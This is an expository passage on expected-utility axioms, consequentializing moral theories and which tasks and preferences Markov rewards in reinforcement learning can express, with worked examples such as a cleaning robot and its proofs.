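Someone who turns down a certain million and then draws ball 11 will regret it bitterly. They will regret it less if they turned down only an 11% chance of a million, because they would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome from "nothing", the two pairs of options no longer differ only in the last column, so the choices do not violate independence.

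A utility function now fits these preferences if it assigns 0 to winning nothing, 0.9 to $1 million, 1 to $2.5 million, and −0.5 to winning nothing with regret. The certain million has a utility of 0.9, which is higher than the gamble's expected utility of 0.1 − 0.005 + 0.801 = 0.896. The 10% chance of $2.5 million has an expected utility of 0.1, which is higher than the 0.099 for the 11% chance of $1 million. Without the regret, the gamble offered against the certain million would have an expected utility of 0.901 and would be preferred.

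The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under this approach, "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that unless the approach was limited, the theory would be empty, both as a description of people and as a standard for them.

Baccelli and Mongin add that the redescription is incomplete. A person who takes the safer option and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed $2.5 million and should regret that too. Even a small penalty of 0.05 for missing the larger prize lowers the value of the certain million to 0.895, below the gamble's 0.896, and the Allais pattern disappears. The regret penalty on ball 11 would have to exceed 0.6 to restore it.

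If regret depends only on what the same ball would have paid under the other option, the regret on ball 11 is the same in both problems, because the loser gets nothing instead of $1 million in each. The Allais choices then violate independence again. Baccelli and Mongin examine formal theories of regret and disappointment and find that a theory can preserve the axiom or produce the Allais choices, but not both. Unlike a mere name for an emotion, a theory of when the emotion occurs and how strong it is can turn out to be wrong.

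### Fixing the goods in advance

Economists often avoid arguments about which distinctions between outcomes are reasonable by listing the goods before they look at the choices. Suppose that on Monday rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and a buyer buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans for $5. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the buyer buys 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, again for $5. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost only $4.

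So on Monday the buyer could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the spare dollar on more food. If more food is always better, Monday's bundle must have the higher utility. The same reasoning about Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function that increases with the amounts of rice and beans can fit both purchases. The function has to be increasing for this to follow, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles might pick anything.

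Dating the goods removes the conflict. Treat Monday's rice and Tuesday's rice as different goods, do the same for beans, and define utility as

Monday rice + 2 × Monday beans + 2 × Tuesday rice + Tuesday beans.

This utility function increases with the amount of each good. Its weights are the prices on the day, so $5 can buy at most 5 units of utility each day, and the buyer's bundle provides exactly 5. The same method fits any purchases that use up the budget, whatever the prices.

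Economists call such checks revealed-preference tests. A purchase shows that the chosen bundle is at least as good for the buyer as any other bundle they could have afforded, and better than any that would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes, meaning that it fits some increasing utility function, if and only if no chain of these comparisons leads from a bundle back to itself with a "better" somewhere along the way. Whenever some increasing function fits, so does a continuous one with no increasing returns, so purchases that pass the test can't refute the common assumption of diminishing returns.

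If prices had stayed the same all week while the budget changed, any purchases that used up the budget would have passed the test. A failure doesn't prove that the buyer is confused. A guest who loves rice may have come on Tuesday, in which case it is reasonable to count the same food on different days as different goods. Purchases that fail the test refute only the combined hypothesis that the buyer maximises one unchanging function of undated rice and beans and always prefers more. Researchers who look for a utility function in a language model's choices also have to decide what to hold fixed.

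### The same dispute in ethics

Act-consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus pain and therefore permits killing an innocent person whenever that would increase the total. Other moral theories forbid this. To "consequentialize" such a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes act-consequentialism give the same verdicts.

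The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a general recipe, which is to rank the outcome of every act a theory permits above the outcomes of the available acts it forbids. If a theory forbids breaking the Ten Commandments, we rank outcomes in which the agent keeps them above those in which the agent breaks them. This works because an outcome here includes the act itself as well as its effects. The recipe closely resembles the indicator utility function.

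Some moral verdicts can be represented only by a ranking of outcomes that differs from person to person. According to common sense, Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so if everybody shared the same ranking, Abe should break his promise. Consequentializers therefore give Abe a ranking in which breaking his own promise is worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs.

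Dreier, in later work, accepts that all this is only notation. If every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, the theory and its counterpart differ only as 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. We can also convert in the other direction, turning utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure.

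Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that some theories cannot be rewritten this way. A theory might imply that in certain dilemmas every available act is wrong. But if the ranking is transitive and there are finitely many acts, at least one outcome has no other ranked above it, and consequentialism permits the act that leads to it. Dreier answers that no plausible theory contains such dilemmas. Martin Peterson would instead allow the ranking to be circular, which keeps the rewriting possible but gives up transitivity, one of the few conditions that restricted it.

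Others, including Robert Nozick, have called the rewriting a gimmick. For people who consequentialize because they find consequentialism convincing, the best reply is that their ranking has independent support, because it reflects what a person ought to prefer. The ranking can therefore conflict with a judgement about what is right. A parent might judge that it is right to turn a daughter in to the police, and also that a parent ought to prefer the outcome in which that does not happen. A consequentialist has to give up one of these judgements, whereas the general recipe would adjust the ranking to match the judgement about what is right.

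Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that the rewriting also removes the reason for wanting it. Suppose the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. If only effects count, one death is better than five. To forbid the push, the consequentializer has to say that the killing is bad in itself. Muñoz argues that consequentialism was attractive because the whole point of acting seemed to be to produce results, and that it loses this attraction if two acts can differ in value apart from their effects.

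Seth Lazar consequentializes in order to extend moral theories to risky cases. Many theories give clear verdicts only when the agent knows what will happen, but decision theory can extend those verdicts to cases of risk once the ranking of outcomes has numbers. The extension can produce results that the original theory never contained. Suppose a theory forbids killing an innocent person, whatever is at stake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out, a great many acts carry some tiny chance of killing somebody. If killing is infinitely worse than everything else, almost all of these acts become wrong, and the ranking violates continuity. If killing has a finite utility, however low, then a small enough risk of it is acceptable for an ordinary benefit such as a drive to the shops. A defender of the absolute rule could avoid both results by rewriting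 the outcomes again to include the risk the agent took, but then the utilities from riskless cases would no longer determine the verdicts in risky ones.

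## Behaviours that no Markov reward can single out

Reinforcement learning usually assigns rewards to individual steps rather than to whole histories. Under a Markov reward, the same step always earns the same amount, whatever came before it. The agent still maximises a discounted total, but the designer can no longer assign a separate number to each history. As a result, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express, although one can almost always express the task of following a particular policy.

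### What a Markov reward can do

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen. In each room it either sweeps or mops, and whichever it does, it then moves to the other room. The state is the room it is in. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state assigns one action to each room, so there are four such policies.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to sweep the kitchen and mop the hall. A reward R(s, a) that is 1 when a is the policy's action in state s, and 0 otherwise, makes this policy optimal. With γ = 0.9, the robot earns 10 by following the policy and only 5.26 by sweeping both rooms. A reward built this way makes any deterministic policy that ignores history optimal in any finite Markov decision process. It is the indicator utility function without the memory, which isn't needed to check such a policy. If a task is just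 one such policy, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the question of whether a Markov reward can express it "rather trivial" in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

The one exception arises if the house also has a cellar that the robot never enters. Two policies that differ only in the cellar produce the same behaviour and earn the same total starting from the kitchen, so no reward can make one better than the other. The indicator reward singles out a policy completely only if we also compare policies with the robot starting in the cellar.

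Rewards that depend only on the state can single out fewer behaviours. The cleaning robot reaches the hall whether it sweeps or mops the kitchen, so if it gets rewards only for being in a room, all four policies tie. The problem can also arise when actions lead to different places. Suppose a guard robot can stay in its room or go to the other one, and the designer wants it to patrol both rooms endlessly. If the rooms have equal rewards, every policy ties. If one room has a higher reward, the robot does best by going there and staying. No reward on rooms alone makes patrolling the only optimal policy, but a reward of 1 for each change of room does.

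### Three kinds of task

A designer often wants to specify more than a single best policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward function. In one example, the agent moves on a grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, it doesn't distinguish between walking into the fire and dawdling at the start, since neither is optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that training seldom finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

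Abel and colleagues therefore study three kinds of task. Alice may specify a set of acceptable policies. She may order policies, for example as great, good or terrible. Or she may order trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. This can express a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" uses a strict standard and a loose one for sets of policies. The strict standard requires all the acceptable policies to tie for best and every unacceptable policy to do worse, while the loose one requires only that each acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one. Suppose Alice will accept anything from the cleaning robot except mopping both rooms. If each sweep earns 1 and each mop earns 0, the robot totals 10 for sweeping both rooms, 5.26 for sweeping only the kitchen, 4.74 for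 sweeping only the hall and 0 for mopping both. This reward meets the loose standard, but no reward meets the strict one. If sweeping both rooms ties with sweeping only the kitchen, then sweeping the hall must be worth the same as mopping it. Likewise, if sweeping both rooms ties with sweeping only the hall, then sweeping the kitchen must be worth the same as mopping it. Mopping both rooms would therefore tie with the acceptable policies.

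Their main negative result is that, for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

### Each action in exactly one room

The proof uses two states and two actions, as in the cleaning robot example. Suppose Alice wants the robot to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which. Let x₁ be the discounted total reward the robot earns in the kitchen if it always sweeps there, and x₂ the total if it always mops there. Let y₁ and y₂ be the same totals for the hall.

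| Kitchen | Hall | Does Alice accept it? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | Yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| Mop | Sweep | Yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | x₁ + y₁ |
| Mop | Mop | No | x₂ + y₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger, so no Markov reward can express this task, even by the loose standard. A set of acceptable policies is a simple ordering of policies, so some tasks of the second kind can't be expressed either. The same is true of the third kind, because two-step trajectories have the same pattern of sums.

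Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or changing where the actions lead, does not help. Rewarding the robot whenever its action differs from its previous one works, because both acceptable policies then earn the maximum. But that reward depends on the previous action, which the state does not record. One remedy is a reward machine, which adds enough memory to make such a reward Markov (*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, 2025).

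### Moving in the same direction

Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever one that is. The state is the robot's position, and four policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right.

Suppose the robot may start in any cell. If "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then both moves are optimal in every cell, so a robot that alternates between them in a staircase pattern is also optimal. A move to the right earns the same reward whether it continues a straight line or turns a corner, because the robot's position does not record its previous direction.

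The example is less convincing if the robot always starts in the same cell and its moves never go wrong. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for every move that continues in a straight line from the starting cell, including pushes against the wall at the end of the line, so that only straight paths earn the maximum. The four policies still tie with some others, but only with policies that also follow a straight path and differ from them in cells the robot never reaches, as in the cellar problem.

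A short web article with the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), gives a version without this weakness. The robot should circle an obstacle in the middle of the grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both policies visit every cell on the loop. If both are optimal, then both directions are optimal in every cell, so stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells is also optimal, even though the robot then never circles the obstacle.

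### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For a task of one of the three kinds in a known finite environment, Abel and colleagues' method either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For each policy, it calculates the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later times. For example, a robot that sweeps the kitchen and mops the hall has a count of 5.26 for sweeping the kitchen, 4.74 for mopping the hall and 0 for everything else. The policy's value is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

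The rewards are the unknowns, and each requirement of the task becomes a linear equation or inequality in them. Linear programming, a standard technique for problems of this form, then finds the rewards that give the largest margin ε between acceptable and unacceptable policies. The rewards need a fixed limit, since otherwise doubling them all would double the margin. If the largest ε is above zero, the method returns the rewards that produce it; otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

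In the sweeping and mopping task, the acceptable policies must beat sweeping both rooms by at least ε, so mopping the hall must be worth at least ε more than sweeping it. They must also beat mopping both rooms by at least ε, so sweeping the kitchen must be worth at least ε more than mopping it. Sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall therefore beats the reverse arrangement by at least 2ε. The strict standard requires these two policies to tie, so ε can't be above zero.

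Comparing the acceptable policies with every unacceptable one would often take too long. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million deterministic policies, but only 30 differ from a given policy in exactly one state. Abel and colleagues prove that it is enough to check these neighbours of the acceptable policies, which they call the fringe. Their proof relies on the policy-improvement theorem, which implies that if a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some one state improves it there and makes it no worse elsewhere. Repeating such changes leads to an optimal policy.

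Suppose every acceptable policy beats every policy in the fringe. A series of improvements that starts from an acceptable policy can't enter the fringe, because every policy there is worse. It would have to pass through the fringe to reach an unacceptable policy, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A series of improvements that starts from an unacceptable policy must then pass through the fringe before it reaches the optimum. The unacceptable policy is therefore no better than some policy in the fringe, so every acceptable policy beats it.

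The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, though an ordering of all the policies can itself be enormous. The method also requires that any number can be used as a reward. If Alice may use only a fixed list of values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether a reward exists for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems. In a 2022 extended abstract, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest that finding that no reward exists can warn the designer that the state description leaves out something the task depends on.

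The policy-improvement theorem also implies that no Markov reward can express a task with exactly two acceptable policies if those policies differ in two or more states. If either policy can be improved, some change to its action in a single state gives a policy at least as good, which cannot be the other acceptable one because the two differ in more than one state. If neither can be improved, copying the action in one state where they differ from one policy to the other produces a third policy that is equally good. In both cases, an unacceptable policy does at least as well as an acceptable one.

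Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the 2021 result as the claim that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward can express. The quick test shows that this is true if at least two states offer a choice of actions. It is false for an environment with one state, where a reward of 1 for each acceptable action expresses any set of policies.

### How often random tasks fail

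Abel and colleagues also measured how often a suitable reward exists in small environments. By default, these had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen probabilities for where each action led. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually two policies per set, and ran their method on every set. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

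In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward fell as the sets grew, and fell markedly as the policies in a set became less alike. Many sets met only the loose standard, because a reward could make the acceptable policies better than the rest but could not make them equally good. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

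The quick test explains much of this. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in a single state. If we draw two different policies uniformly at random, the chance that some Markov reward expresses the pair is therefore at most 10%, and it is lower if we deliberately choose policies that differ in many states.

The experiment shows that failures are common among random sets, but not that they are common among tasks people would give. Many ordinary instructions say which actions are allowed in each state, such as "never mop the kitchen". A reward of 1 for every allowed action expresses any such instruction, apart from differences in states the agent never reaches. Failures arise when what is acceptable in one state depends on what the agent does in another, as when a robot must go around an obstacle in either direction but mustn't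 turn back.

A further experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward the method had designed. The robot moved on the grid with the goal and the fire, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. Next to the fire, both took the safe action, at right angles to the direct route, and relied on slips to make progress. With the designed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on behaviour that nearly matched them. The designed reward had an obvious advantage, because it was built from the acceptable policies, both of which Alice had to write out in full.

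### One reward for several environments

All these results concern a single known environment. Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that works in all of them.

Their proof uses two environments with the same states and actions, which we can picture as two buildings. In each, the robot starts in a lobby and goes to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Both rooms have buttons A and B. In the first building, A keeps the robot where it is and B sends it to the other room. In the second, A sends it to the other room and B keeps it where it is. The task is to press A in the red room and B in the blue room.

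In the first building, a robot that does this always ends up in the red room and stays there, so a reward of 1 for the red room and −1 for the blue room works. In the second building, the same button presses take the robot to the blue room and keep it there, so the rewards must be reversed. No single reward on rooms works for both buildings, because it would have to rank the red room both above and below the blue one.

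Here the assumption that an agent maximises reward becomes a restriction on behaviour. Suppose somebody watches a robot press A in the red room and B in the blue room in both buildings. Its behaviour in either building alone is consistent with maximising some reward on rooms, but no single reward on rooms makes these button presses the only optimal ones in both buildings. A robot that was trying to reach the red room would press different buttons once the wiring had changed. Abel and Ho describe a similar test that psychologists use on rats. If the experimenter moves the water in a maze and the rat soon stops going to the old place, its behaviour was aimed at the water and was not just a habit.

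This conclusion assumes that rewards depend only on the room. If they can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for A in the red room and 1 for B in the blue room works in both buildings, and the observer can't rule anything out. Abel and colleagues' proof covers only rewards on states, though they suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards.

The cleaning robot gives such a case for orderings of policies. Suppose Alice thinks it best to sweep both rooms, worst to mop both, and equally bad to mop only the kitchen or only the hall. When the robot alternates between rooms and γ = 0.9, its discounted visits total 5.26 for the kitchen and 4.74 for the hall. Mopping only the kitchen and mopping only the hall then have equal returns only if the reward advantage of sweeping over mopping is 0.90 times as large in the kitchen as in the hall. If the robot instead goes to either room with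 equal probability after each step, the totals become 5.5 and 4.5, and the ratio has to be 0.82. A reward on state–action pairs can match Alice's ordering in either environment alone, but no such reward can match it in both.

This failure is slight and would not matter to a designer who could tolerate a small difference between the two lapses. When a designer needs one reward for several environments, the linear-programming method still works. It combines the constraints from all the environments into a single problem, then either finds a common reward or shows that none exists.

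### Several rewards at once

Designers often have several aims, such as making a car arrive quickly and use little fuel. Skalse and Abate prove that one Markov reward can reproduce an ordering of policies based on several rewards only if the ordering is equivalent to ranking policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes many natural rules, such as requiring a robot that delivers food to two households to maximise the smaller of their two totals. Under that rule, the robot's best next delivery may depend on how much each household has already received.

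Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the rewards separate and sets a minimum total for each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum. The task of sweeping one room and mopping the other needs only two rewards. Each mopping earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of moppings must lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is 0 for sweeping both rooms, 4.74 or 5.26 for mopping one, and 10 for mopping both, so only the two policies that mop one room and sweep the other are acceptable.

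Miura proves that this always works for deterministic policies in a single environment, provided that no unacceptable policy has the same action counts as an acceptable one. If we plot every policy's counts as a point, the points fill a region with flat sides, and the deterministic policies lie at its corners. Each reward and its minimum make a straight cut through this region. A straight cut can remove any one corner and leave the others, so one reward for each unacceptable policy is always enough, though fewer may be enough.

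With only one reward and one minimum, every acceptable policy must score at least the minimum and every unacceptable one must score below it. This is impossible in the cleaning task, because a coin toss between the two acceptable policies gives exactly the same average counts as a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones. Miura suggests that such tasks violate the independence axiom. They do if the outcomes are single steps such as "mops the hall", because the two coin tosses are then the same lottery, yet Alice would have to prefer one to the other. If the outcomes are whole histories, the lotteries are different and there is no violation.

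The same coincidence prevents Miura's minimums from excluding some random behaviour. A robot that tosses a coin in every room to decide whether to sweep or mop averages a discounted total of 5 moppings, so it passes, even though it will often mop both rooms in a row. No choice of rewards and minimums could accept the two wanted policies and exclude this robot, because its average counts lie exactly halfway between theirs.

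For deterministic policies, however, the extra rewards remove nearly all the restrictions that a single Markov reward imposed. In a single known environment, for any set of policies that behave differently from one another, some collection of rewards and minimums picks out that set. Saying that an agent's acceptable policies are those that meet some such collection therefore rules out almost nothing, unless we also limit the number of rewards or require the same rewards to work in other environments.

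## Which preferences a Markov reward can represent

No Markov reward can represent certain tasks, such as sweeping one room and mopping the other. A condition on preferences that holds exactly when a Markov reward exists would explain what these tasks have in common. Researchers have looked for one partly because of the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's 2004 claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

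### A fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues asked what must be true of a goal for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as preferences over lotteries on finite histories. The environment isn't part of the goal and only limits which histories can happen. At each time, a policy gives a lottery on the histories so far, and one policy is better than another if, from some time onward, the agent always prefers the first policy's lottery to the second's.

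If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories, and the reward for a step t after a history h can again be the change in utility,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h followed by t. The hypothesis is then true but trivial, because each reward may depend on everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, r(t), Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

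This axiom compares the strength of preferences, which lotteries make possible. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C to D. If they are indifferent between a fair coin toss between A and D and one between B and C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so they prefer A to B exactly as strongly as C to D. Any other ratio between the two strengths can be measured with a biased coin.

Write t·A for the lottery A with step t placed in front of it. The axiom requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

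- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

In terms of utility, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]. Placing t before two futures may shrink the difference in their utilities, but always by the same factor, and it never reverses the difference. If t is an hour's wait and γ(t) = 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures the wait delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

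The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if expected utility represents them and, for some r and γ,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with u equal to 0 for the empty history. To get from the axioms to the formula, let A be the history h and B the empty history, and write r(t) for the utility of t on its own. The axiom then gives the formula directly. The latest revision of the paper comes with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

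The fifth axiom greatly restricts the utilities an agent can assign to histories. With two actions and ten observations, there are 20 possible steps and about 10²⁶ histories of twenty steps. The four basic axioms allow a separate utility for each of these histories. Under the fifth, 40 numbers determine all the utilities, a reward and a γ for each possible step. The utilities of short histories are enough to find these numbers. If a step is worth 1 when it happens once and 1.9 when it happens twice in a row, its γ is 0.9. Three in a row must then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and an agent that values them differently violates the axiom.

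The preferences therefore determine the discount factor, which can differ between steps. If it is always 1, the agent cares about the undiscounted total. If it is 0 at the end of an episode, later rewards do not count towards that episode.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier results. Silviu Pitis began this line of work in 2019, using preferences over state-policy pairs. In Pitis's result, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restates it, the value of an action is its reward plus a discount times the average value of what follows, where the discount may depend on the state and action. Pitis argued that a single fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

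Pitis needed two axioms and a further assumption beyond the basic four axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, replaced them with one axiom, memorylessness, which requires an agent to rank the futures available from a state the same way however the agent reached that state. The utility of a history is then r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is any positive multiplier. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may also be any positive number.

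Apart from steps with a discount of 0, Bowling and colleagues' axiom of temporal γ-indifference therefore requires the agent to ignore the past when it compares futures, and rules out multipliers above 1. Suppose a quiz contestant can draw a joker that doubles all later winnings. The contestant ranks the later questions the same way with or without the joker, so the preferences are memoryless, but the axiom excludes them because the joker has a multiplier of 2.

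Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also study two stronger conditions. Additivity fixes every multiplier at 1, and path-obliviousness makes utility depend only on where a history starts and ends.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | One per history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × utility of the rest | Two per step |
| Additivity | Sum of r(t) | One per step |
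| Path-obliviousness | φ(final state) − φ(first state) | One per state |

Only the result counts in chess, so it is path-oblivious, unlike figure skating. A path-oblivious agent gains nothing by going in a circle. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to run a marathon in under four hours and sets the extra goal of improving on the previous day's time. If slipping back isn't penalised, the runner does best by repeatedly slipping back and improving. A penalty for each slip equal to the reward for the matching improvement removes this incentive.

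### Attitudes to risk

Some reasonable preferences violate the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first gets a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance outcomes are equally likely, and the designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus k times the variance of the total.

| Second reward chosen | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score if k = 3 |
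|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − k/4, so if k is above 2, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward. That requires memory, because the agent is in the same state whatever the first reward was. With a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so no Markov reward can make choosing the opposite the only optimal policy.

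Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom, but the variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the agent follows "always 1" with probability two-thirds and "opposite of the first" otherwise. With k = 3, this mixture scores 0.67, which is lower than either policy, whereas its expected total reward would lie between theirs. If the state records the first reward, a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite makes the designer's best policy the only optimal one. Even then, no reward can reproduce the designer's whole ranking.

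Economists more often model caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as total reward grows, and the resulting preferences satisfy all four basic axioms. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a 50% chance of 11. Suppose its utility is the square root of its total reward. If it starts with nothing, the certain reward has an expected utility of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66, so it takes the certain reward. If it already has 100, the certain reward has an expected utility of 10.25 and the gamble 10.27, so it gambles. Its ranking of the same two options depends on what it earned earlier, so its preferences are not memoryless.

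Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If two Markov rewards rank all histories in the same order, with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, then one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So the second reward's return cannot be the square root, logarithm or any other curved function of the first's.

The fixed discount factor matters here. Let G be an undiscounted total of gains g(t), none of them negative, and let utility be 1 − e^(−G), another standard function for cautious agents. Then

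u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−g(t))) + e^(−g(t)) × u(h),

which has the form in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with γ(t) = e^(−g(t)). Each gain reduces the weight of later ones. This agent is cautious, but its caution doesn't depend on how much it already has, so it can ignore its past.

### Limits on an average

Reinforcement learning researchers often give an agent one reward to maximise and require it to keep the expected total of a second reward above some minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate independence. Here is their example with invented figures for a taxi company that wants to maximise earnings while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above:

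| Driving style | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | −1 |
| Normal | 1 | 0 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 1 |

The company prefers a coin toss between normal and very cautious driving to fast driving, which breaks the safety limit. If each option is then mixed half and half with very cautious driving, the first mixture earns 0.25 with a safety score of 0.75, and the second earns 1 with a safety score of 0, which is allowed. The company now prefers the second mixture, a reversal that independence forbids.

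The reversal happens because the limit applies to an average, so cautious trips can offset fast ones. If the company instead refused any chance of fast driving, however high the earnings, it could satisfy independence but would violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with constraints do not always fit their definition of a goal. That describes their theorem fairly, but it is a weak defence of the reward hypothesis, because a company with many cars could sensibly want to limit an average.

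Training a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model violates the independence axiom too. But the axiom's scope is also open to choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* applies it only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Under this narrower axiom, a bonus for acting randomly can follow from the agent's preferences.

### One number or several

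Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, which is a different claim from the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Silver and colleagues accept that a reward designed for the purpose can produce any behaviour, but their hypothesis is stronger because the reward is simple and does not specify the abilities.

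They also say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents must balance conflicting objectives and that a weighted sum can never favour some compromises between them. Suppose a robot can deliver ten meals to one of two households and none to the other, or four meals to each. If the weights on the two households add up to 1, one of the unequal deliveries always scores at least 5, while the equal delivery scores 4. No weighting favours the equal delivery, although a designer who cares most about the worse-off household would choose it.

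This argument depends on what the designer cares about. If only averages matter, the robot can toss a coin to decide which household gets all ten meals. Each household then receives five on average, so the equal delivery of four meals each is a poor compromise. If every delivery matters, the designer can set the utility to the number of meals received by the household that gets fewer. The equal delivery then scores 4 and both unequal ones score 0. This utility still assigns a single number to each history, but it isn't a weighted sum of one reward for each household.

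The two sides also allow rewards to depend on different things. In Silver and colleagues' framework, the reward can depend on the whole history, so the environment can reward the robot for each increase in the smaller total. Such a reward can represent a square-root utility in the same way. Skalse and Abate's negative results concern Markov rewards, so they do not refute Silver and colleagues' statement about risk.

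Strict priorities are harder for a single reward to represent. Suppose a designer wants the safest policy and considers speed only to break ties. No gain in speed then makes up for even a tiny loss of safety. This violates continuity, so no utility function can represent the preference, even on whole histories. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such priorities. Abel and Ho list these priorities as more expressive than Markov rewards but unsuited to dynamic programming, the usual method of finding a good policy by working backwards from later steps. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, Markov rewards also cannot rank policies by how many of several targets each policy meets.

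Vamplew and colleagues argue that pain and hunger can't share one reward because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. This doesn't follow if the reward can depend on the state of the body. However, Pitis and two colleagues showed in 2022 that different discount factors do cause a problem. Suppose an agent discounts one objective by 0.5 per step and another by 0.9, and at each step it can get 2 units of the first or 1.5 of the second. It should take the first objective now, since 2 is more than 1.5, but switch to the second at the next step even if the state hasn't changed, because after discounting the two are worth 1 and 1.35.

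An agent that receives the rewards separately can also learn about each one and adapt quickly if their importance changes, because it has much more information than an agent that has only ever received their sum.

### Instructions about what is possible

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which they call modal tasks because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

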